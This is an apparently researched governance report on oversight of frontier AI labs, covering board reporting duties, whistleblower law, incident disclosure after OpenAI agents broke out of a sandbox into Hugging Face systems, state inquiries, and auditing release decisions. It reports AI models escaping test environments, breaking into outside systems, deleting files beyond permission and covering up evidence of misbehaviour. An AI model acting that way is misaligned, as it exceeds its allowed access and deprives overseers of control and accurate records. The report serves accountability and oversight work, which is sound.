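Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed others. He said that OpenAI had not pushed back and that, in his experience, it had not put profit ahead of safety. His testimony is good evidence of how management responds to the committee's requests, but weaker evidence about matters the committee never heard about. He also testified two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

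Kolter's own right to information depends on what management tells the company's board. As chair, he may attend all of that board's meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information management gives them. Management therefore can't share this information with the board and leave him out, but the right doesn't help him if management withholds it from both.

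The company has also made a less noticed but possibly more useful commitment to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the committee could ask for analysts, engineers and access to test results. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. If it had none, the Foundation's directors share the blame, because the agreement lets them insist on staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems unlikely to hire investigators, since he testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

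*OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' one-year review, counts 11 Foundation directors, all but two of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's September 2026 appointment along with a place on the committee, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government, so he should know which records to ask for. He is also an uncomfortable choice for management, having written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

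The attorneys general depend on what OpenAI tells them, much as the directors do. California's attorney general relied solely on information and promises from the company, according to their agreement. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, so he can question them regularly, but he has no independent way of finding out what to ask.

### Anthropic's board and trustees

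Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have firmer rights to regular safety reports, but they hear about most decisions only after the executives have approved a plan. When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it wrote that the trustees would also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

The trustees' main power is to choose directors, which is a strong check on a company that drifts over several years but a slow one on a release planned for next week. OpenAI's committee is better equipped to stop a launch, while Anthropic's written schedule of reports makes it less likely that directors will go months without a report.

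OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards stock market listings in 2026, Ortutay and O'Brien reported in May. Listed companies must make regular disclosures to investors, which gives directors another reason to ask about serious incidents. But those disclosures cover what matters to shareholders, which may not include a near miss in a test. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Anthropic's trustees need the same assurance about their notice rights and their power over board seats.

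### Whether the committee heard the 2026 warnings

Published evidence does not show whether OpenAI's committee knew, before the break-in, about the two employees' emails, the May sighting of the message board or the June alert. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI's statements concern the period after the break-in. In July a spokesperson said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

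The emails are a better test of management's reporting than the message board, which the leaders of incident response did not know about and so could not have reported. Senior executives had read and answered the emails and were in a position to tell the committee, whose job includes reviewing how the company develops models.

Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing. That is a fair standard for the directors' conduct after the emails became public on 29 September. Whether it is fair for the months before depends on whether anyone had told them.

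In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two advisory groups. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that Balesni had talked to board members and top executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable. So some directors had probably heard about the general problem of monitoring, but this doesn't show that they knew about the specific tests.

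The three deny OpenAI's charge that they mishandled information. When the company responded to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, it did not link that charge to the Hugging Face incident. The three also write that employees no longer know where the line is. Staff who are unsure what they may discuss will be slower to talk to directors, and the committee can't fix that by being willing to listen.

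### Choices for a board

Directors should decide what they want to be told about, and how soon, before there is anything to report. The deadlines in this table are suggestions, and a board could reasonably choose others.

| Event | When the committee should hear |
|---|---|
| A model gets outside its test environment or into anyone else's systems | Within 24 hours |
| Tests suggest that a model may have crossed a danger threshold | Within 24 hours |
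| An executive rejects a written safety concern | Within 72 hours, with the concern and the reply in full |
| The company plans a release or wide internal use of a new model | At least seven days before |
| The company plans to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern | Before the dismissal takes effect |

Under the first rule, the committee would have heard about the 27 June alert by the next day, nine days before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Directors might have accepted the on-call staff's explanation, but they might also have asked whether anyone had seen something similar, which would have given management a reason to find the team that had. Under the third rule, they would have received the employees' emails and the executives' answer.

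A part-time committee could easily receive more of these reports than it can read. It needs at least one or two analysts who work for the Foundation, not the company, to read everything and call a director when something can't wait. Outside testers could also help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments, begun in November 2026, by four outside groups working inside the company. The committee could ask to receive their findings at the same time as management does.

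Directors should also meet safety staff without managers in the room, and should choose whom they meet. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. Suppose five of them know about a serious problem and would mention it in private. If the committee meets 12 people at random each quarter, it has a 27% chance of reaching at least one of the five in any quarter, and 75% over a year if it picks new people each time. That is too slow for an urgent danger, so anyone should also be able to ask for a meeting. The random meetings still help people who ask, because a manager who sees a name on the list can't tell whether that person asked to be there.

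Some executives will object that direct contact between directors and staff undermines them, and it can if directors start giving instructions to engineers or treat every complaint as fact. A workable rule is that directors may ask staff any question but may not give them instructions, and that they must raise a complaint with management before acting on it unless doing so would expose the source or endanger the evidence.

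Records let a board check what it hears without relying on someone to speak up. The committee's analysts could choose one factual claim from each management report and ask for the document behind it. Asking for the three approvals from the Deployment Safety Board would have taken a director a few minutes. The analysts could also compare the software's list of models in use with the models that management has mentioned, and read some of the alerts that responders dismissed. They should pick the records themselves, because management would mostly choose records it is happy to share.

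A board also needs a plan for using its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive. Before doing so, directors should have their own lawyer, a record of the evidence they have tried to verify, and a written explanation they can give staff on the day without naming sources. They should hear the chief executive's answer first if they can do so safely. If they can't, they should say why and arrange for someone independent to hear it soon afterwards.

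## Reporting outside the company

If directors reject a warning or never receive it, an employee who still thinks the danger is real has to decide whether to tell someone outside the company. The case for doing so is strongest when managers have had a fair chance to act, or when the complaint is about the managers themselves. If harm could come within days, it may be reasonable not to wait for them.

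Employment contracts can discourage staff from reporting concerns outside the company. Confidentiality agreements bar them from sharing the company's information, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms in May 2024. The next month, staff of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology's risks. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the state's law to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

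The complaint continued after OpenAI's terms ended. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley's office wrote in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged current and former staff from going to the federal government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* later described the companies' use of such agreements as "alleged", so the claim is better read as an accusation than a finding.

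### Where an employee can take a concern

The most detailed American law in force is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or to sign contracts that prevent such disclosures. A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition probably excludes product engineers and does not mention contractors. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel for raising concerns and the duty to tell staff their rights, but found the protections inadequate.

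The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

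| Route | What an employee can take there | Protection under Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| The company's anonymous channel | A good-faith concern about catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Anonymity, with monthly news of the investigation |
| The state attorney general or a federal authority | The same, with reasonable cause | A ban on retaliation and on contracts that prevent the report |
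| A legislator | Evidence of a breach of law, given to an official inquiry | An older state law; SB 53 does not list legislators |
| A court | A claim that the company retaliated | Temporary court orders, lawyers' fees and a favourable burden of proof |
| The press | Whatever the employee is willing to risk sharing | None in SB 53 |

An employee does not have to try the company first. The law lists the attorney general alongside managers and sets no order between them.

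Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide the anonymous channel. They must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report, so the channel must carry messages both ways without revealing that person's identity. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter. A report filed just after one quarterly summary could take almost three months to reach the board. The company need not show a report to an officer accused in it, but the law doesn't clearly forbid the company from doing so.

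Staff also have to know about the channel and trust it. SB 53 requires a workplace notice or an annual written one, which does more to inform staff than to earn their trust. A lab could run an anonymous survey asking its safety staff whether they know who reads the reports and whether they would file one, then publish the results and the number of respondents. OpenAI has only about 200 people working on safety, so it could survey all of them.

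An employee can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the safety rules. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge considering a temporary order must also weigh whether the dismissal will discourage colleagues from reporting concerns.

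Legal protection depends heavily on who receives the disclosure. In the dispute over the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, SB 53 would not protect disclosures to outside researchers. It could protect a warning to a manager, possibly including what Mikita Balesni told top executives. Balesni would still have to show that he was a covered employee, that his warning met the law's test and that it contributed to his dismissal.

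Court proceedings can also reveal facts that no employee volunteered, but they are slow. Mira Murati's sworn account of the disputed exemption from the Deployment Safety Board came about two and a half years after the events.

### A skipped review of an unreleased model

Suppose an employee learns that much of the company has begun using a powerful new model without the safety review that the company's published framework requires. The company does not plan to release the model.

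California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Skipping a review that the framework required would therefore break the law, and an employee could report it without reason to think anyone was in danger. If the review were required only by an internal policy or promised only to the board, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. So a company can narrow its staff's protection by moving a promise out of the framework.

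Coverage also depends on the employee's job. A safety tester would be covered, but an engineer who only uses the model probably wouldn't be. However, the California Legislature left in place an older law that lets any employee report a breach of SB 53. The engineer could rely on that law to report the skipped review, though perhaps not a danger that broke no rule.

People who report a concern need reasonable cause, but they don't have to be right. In February 2026, for example, a tester at OpenAI could have reported that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked misalignment safeguards. The wording of OpenAI's framework would probably have given the tester reasonable cause, even if a court later accepted the company's reading of it.

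The company might not have to tell anyone. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. If nobody made the assessment, there may be nothing to summarise. Kwon and Casper note that the state gets no underlying test data and cannot independently verify the summaries. The state could close much of this gap by requiring each summary to list every frontier model in internal use and the date of its last review, so that a missing review would leave a blank.

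The company would commit a further breach if it claimed to be following its framework, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so the publicity would probably do more damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Before those amendments, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the Act. The Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it might not cover a model that only staff in San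 Francisco use.

In the European Union, companies have to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper found that companies must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly have the company's general safety framework, which describes the review but wouldn't show that staff had skipped it. Separate EU legislation protects whistleblowers.

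The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced that May, could help people whom SB 53 leaves out. Senator Grassley's office says it would cover former as well as current staff. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The bill would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and "AI violations", so the employee in the example would have to argue that a skipped review was one of these. Despite support from 22 groups, the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and does not appear to have become law since.

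### Incidents that companies must report

Companies have clearer reporting duties after an incident. Under SB 53, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CIO Dive reported that New York would allow 72 hours. If both laws had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, and the reporting periods had started when OpenAI's responders linked it to their own tests, California's deadline would have been 4 August and New York's 23 July.

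KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception is for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. OpenAI probably still had no duty to report, because the agents would have had to deceive the company in a way that showed the increased risk. But a company can't assume that calling something a test exempts it.

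OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how many similar incidents other companies have not disclosed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished.

Even when a company reports, the public may learn little. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries with names removed and cases combined. These could show a rise in incidents but not who approved what.

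### The state inquiries

Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users before the break-in. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported the subpoenas in June. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing, and warned that a court could penalise it if it didn't. They also demanded that no employee suffer for protected whistleblowing.

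The attorneys general demanded the records eight weeks before *The New York Times* reported the two employees' emails about monitoring, and their demand would have covered those emails. They based their letter on public reporting, including a Reuters article that relied on people familiar with OpenAI's training practices. Sources who spoke to the press without SB 53's protection therefore helped start an official inquiry, in which the attorneys general could seek documents that reporters had no power to demand.

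Alabama went further on 24 August, when its Attorney General's Office announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and all related documents.

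The subpoena's definition of OpenAI includes the OpenAI Foundation and board members, so a full response could show whether directors had seen the warnings. If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must still identify the author, the recipients, the date and the subject. So if a lawyer had written that a model didn't need a review, the state would learn that the opinion existed, even if it could not read it.

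The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, followed with subpoenas. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California's subpoena is part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported Delaware's subpoena on 2 November. The subpoenas let both offices ask for information that OpenAI has not chosen to share.

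Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions about the break-in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Employees can learn from such a letter which legislators would like to hear from them, though SB 53 would not clearly protect them if they replied privately.

### What staff told Axios

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates for the 24 November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

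OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt it. The spokesperson also mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the one Dario Amodei explained publicly six days later.

This is good evidence of a serious debate inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how many people share the fear. Two dozen people would be about 1% of the 3,000 who worked at OpenAI in mid-2025, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. Worried people also have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. An anonymous staff survey would give a better estimate.

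The debate Mills describes includes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but more of the riskiest decisions would then concern internal models, where the rules have the largest gaps.

### Secrets, mistakes and missing records

Companies can fairly object that outside reports may leak secrets, but the risk depends on who receives them. California's emergency office must limit access to reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know, and the attorney general must weigh trade secrets and national security before passing an employee's report to another agency. A newspaper has no such duties. Employees reporting a skipped review can also reduce the risk themselves. They need to identify the model, the rule, the date its use began and whoever allowed it, but they can nearly always leave out how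 the model works.

Staff who do secret government work may have less protection when they report outside the company. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a lab signed such a contract for its cryptography research, some of its staff could lose the state's protection for reports about that work. No published evidence shows that a lab has done so, but staff should know before they join a project whether their rights change.

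Another objection is that an employee may see only part of what happened, particularly in a company with need-to-know rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab carries out 98 required reviews in a year and skips two. Employees notice both omissions, but they also wrongly believe that 5% of the 98 never happened, because the reviewers worked in a compartment those employees could not enter. The employees then make about seven honest reports, of which only two are correct.

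An investigator with access could settle all seven reports by asking for one document for each. A reporter can't do that and may publish one of the mistaken ones. This is a good reason to ask for the missing document first, as Murati did when she called OpenAI's general counsel, and to try the anonymous channel or a regulator before the press when there is time. It doesn't justify a company ignoring such reports, since two of the seven are true.

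People may also put less in writing. An employee at OpenAI now knows that Alabama has asked for the name of everyone who raised a concern about testing, and an executive knows that an email about the release schedule can end up in a newspaper. Both may prefer to talk in person. The employee still has a reason to write, because a dated message is the best proof that a protected report came before a dismissal. The executive has no such reason, so over time a company's files might contain many warnings from employees but few records of how executives responded.

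States could make this less likely by requesting less information at first. Alabama could have asked for the concerns with a code in place of each name, then requested a name only when it needed to interview someone. That would have given investigators much the same evidence without requiring OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics.

Labs can also protect the most important records by requiring that certain decisions, such as a restart after an incident, take effect only after someone has written down the reason. An executive then can't avoid creating a record by making the decision over the phone, though nervous managers can still discuss everything else informally.

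## Checking afterwards how a decision was made

An executive's written reason for a decision includes only what the executive chose to put on file. To find out whether the review came before the decision, an investigator also needs records made for other purposes, such as test logs, permission settings and ordinary messages about the launch.

Auditors, directors and regulators all want to know when the company decided and what the people who approved the decision knew at the time. They differ mainly in what they can obtain. A regulator can subpoena files and a director can ask to see them, but an outside auditor sees only what the company has agreed to show.

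### The records to ask for

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | The most reliable copy |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested and the version released | Whether the results apply to the model people are using | Fingerprints of both sets of weights, with the tools and instructions attached to each |
| Times of results and approvals | Whether the approver could have read the results | Times logged by software, not dates typed into a form |
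| The access list | Whether a reviewer lacked a fact that colleagues had | The permissions in force on that day, which may differ from today's |
| Objections and answers | Whether anyone addressed the risk | The original messages, not a summary |
| Exceptions | Which steps the company skipped, and on whose authority | The exemption log and any signed legal opinion |
| The first message that treats the decision as made | When refusal stopped being a real possibility | Sales, press and engineering files |

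The last record is the hardest to find, because nobody files it under that name and the safety staff may never have received it. The best method is to search backwards from the launch through the files of the departments that had to prepare for it. A sales contract, a draft press release or an order for extra servers may contain a date that is missing from the safety team's folder. These files tend to be candid, because the people writing them are seldom thinking about the safety review.

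A director with half an hour can start with the signed approval, the test report it cites and the log of which version went live. If the three records don't refer to the same version, the director has good reason to ask for the rest of the files. A regulator should first order the company to preserve its files, then collect accounts of the same events from several departments. An auditor who visits every quarter can choose releases at random, including ones nobody has complained about.

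### An invented release

Suppose a company's stated process requires testers to examine the version it will release and an executive to approve the launch in writing. An auditor finds the following records.

| Day | Event | Where the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers start work on version A, and the automated results arrive that evening | Test log |
| 5 | A tester writes that version A sometimes deleted files it had no permission to touch. Nobody answers | Review channel |
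| 8 | The head of product tells staff that the model will launch on day 14 | Message to all staff |
| 9 | Engineers train the model further, producing version B | Training log |
| 12 | The executive signs the approval, citing the day 0 results | Signed form |
| 14 | The company releases version B | Deployment log |

The approval covers version A, but customers received version B. Nobody did the required review of version B, so this is a bypass even if nobody intended one. The auditor can prove it by comparing the two versions' fingerprints.

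It is harder to prove that the company had decided to launch before the executive signed. The message on day 8 suggests this, because it gave a firm date four days before the approval. The approval itself is some further evidence, since an executive who was still deciding would probably have asked whether anyone had tested the new version or answered the tester.

But the date may only have been a plan. Companies have to book staff and servers before they know the result of a review, and a provisional date does no harm if everyone understands that it depends on approval. The auditor has to check whether the message included that condition and what people did next. If the sales team signed a contract on day 10 that promised the model on day 14 with no exceptions, the date was no longer provisional. If engineers had prepared to keep the old model running in case of a refusal, the date was probably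 still provisional. The auditor should also ask the executive which test result would have led them to refuse.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how strong each fact is as evidence. Suppose the auditor begins with a 20% suspicion that the release was decided in advance, and that staff hear a launch date before approval in 95% of releases decided in advance and 60% of those decided properly. The message on day 8 then raises the suspicion to only 28%. If unconditional contracts turn up in 50% of releases decided in advance and 5% of the others, finding one raises it from 28% to 80%. The calculation treats the two facts as independent, but an early announcement is weak evidence when honest companies make such announcements too.

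The change on day 9 could also have an innocent explanation. Testers might have repeated the tests on version B on day 10, and the executive might have copied the wrong date onto the form. A repeat run would appear in the test log, but the log here contains none.

The executive may also not have known that version B existed. If the engineers announced it only in a channel the executive couldn't open, the executive may have signed in good faith, and the fault lies in selective information sharing. A reply from the executive to the announcement would rule out this explanation.

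Twenty approvals in a row are weak evidence that this executive approves launches without careful review. A careful reviewer who finds a reason to refuse one release in ten would still have a 12% chance of refusing none in 20. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the executive ever moved a date or attached a condition.

The auditor can report the bypass as a fact and the early decision as a judgement, with the evidence for each. Neither finding shows that version B is dangerous. The company still has to test it and decide whether customers should keep using it in the meantime.

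### Files written after the fact

Now suppose the executive learns of the audit on day 20, writes a careful memo about the risks of version B and dates it day 11. The auditor would then have an orderly file describing a review that never happened. With an AI tool, writing such a memo takes a few minutes.

A file assembled after the decision is often too orderly. Real decisions leave drafts, corrections and unanswered questions, and colleagues mention the important documents in other messages. An auditor should be suspicious if the software shows that every document was created on the same afternoon, or if nobody mentioned an important memo before the launch. A late memo isn't necessarily dishonest, since people often write things up after a busy week, but it should carry the date it was written.

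A lab can make backdating much harder by sending a fingerprint of each day's decision file to an outsider. The outsider can't read the file from the fingerprint, but any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed on that day, but not that its contents were true or that the approver read them.

Revised documents need similar care. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a Risk Report that Anthropic was expected to change. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them.

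Test logs also need to be protected from the models being tested. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

An honest company can still hand over incomplete records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This wider search also found the four known cases again, which is a good check on a search method. Whenever a company chooses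 the files, an auditor should ask it to check that its search finds the cases already known.

### What outside checkers were allowed to see

Outside checks differ so much in access that readers learn very little from seeing one called "independent". Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but its tests could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A check like this can inform a release decision but can't show how the company made it.

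The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI went deeper, but on a narrow subject. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything non-public. According to a statement on the first page, no redaction removed anything important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

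That statement is valuable because readers would otherwise have to wonder about every gap, but it still depends on the investigators' word and on their knowing what to ask for. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the work. They also admitted knowing that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are so frank about this pressure, which probably affects anyone who relies on a company's goodwill for access.

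The dates excluded the May sighting of the message board. They included the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, but the agreement covered the behaviour of the agents, not that of OpenAI's staff. Greenblatt's post about the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned remedies as out of scope. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of why it restarted the tests on 7 July.

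METR has also written two reviews of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check.

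METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But METR reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An executive who approves a more capable model therefore can't rely on METR's conclusion, because greater ability removes the main reason for it.

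The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, perhaps for good security reasons. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A checker can notice such a difference only by reading both versions. METR had been able to do so a year earlier, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

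The second review, on 5 November, followed a much longer examination. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

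*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

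Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify. He said they protected commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally would.

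METR did see the date when a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. For a model that never goes on sale, this is the closest equivalent to a launch date. An auditor can use it to check whether the review meant to precede internal deployment actually did. A lab could give the model a code name and publish the date without revealing its training methods.

### Internal audit, standing evaluators and one-off inquiries

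Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for another kind of check in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors examine whether the company's risk management works, including whether safety staff and executives follow their own process. They report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. In Schuett's view, they could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. At the time, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function.

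His article left open how to set one up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers four choices: how much the auditors examine beyond individual models, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they audit. An outside firm is more independent, but each additional outsider adds to the security risk.

| | Internal audit | Standing outside evaluator | One-off inquiry |
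|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reports to the board, but the company pays its staff | Can refuse the company's money, but usually needs its permission to stay | Depends on who appoints the team and sets the questions |
| Access | Potentially every file, including past decisions | Broad if the company agrees, with limits on what the public sees | Only the files, dates and questions in its terms |
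| Cost | Permanent salaries | A skilled team for months at a time | Low for a few days' work, high for a search for root causes |
| Speed | Can start the same day | Fast once inside | Slow to start, because someone has to negotiate access |

Anthropic is now trying the middle option. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's first review of the August report. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

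Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which means, for example, holding no equity in the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building shared with some of them.

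The criticism is strongest on authority, because METR can publish an unwelcome finding, as it did twice that autumn, but can't order Anthropic to stop anything. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which is better for independence than the usual arrangement in accounting, where the audited company pays the auditor. Gyges's point about friendships is fair, but disqualifying reviewers over them would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

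A company also takes on some security risk when it brings in any outsider. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An internal auditor avoids part of this risk, but their colleagues' bonuses may depend on the launch they are auditing.

A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, raised a different difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. She is right about claims such as "this model will not resist human control", but many claims about a decision are much simpler. An auditor can check whether the tested version was the released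 one, or whether a director received an objection before a vote, without a settled science of AI risk. Auditors could begin with these claims while researchers work on the harder ones.

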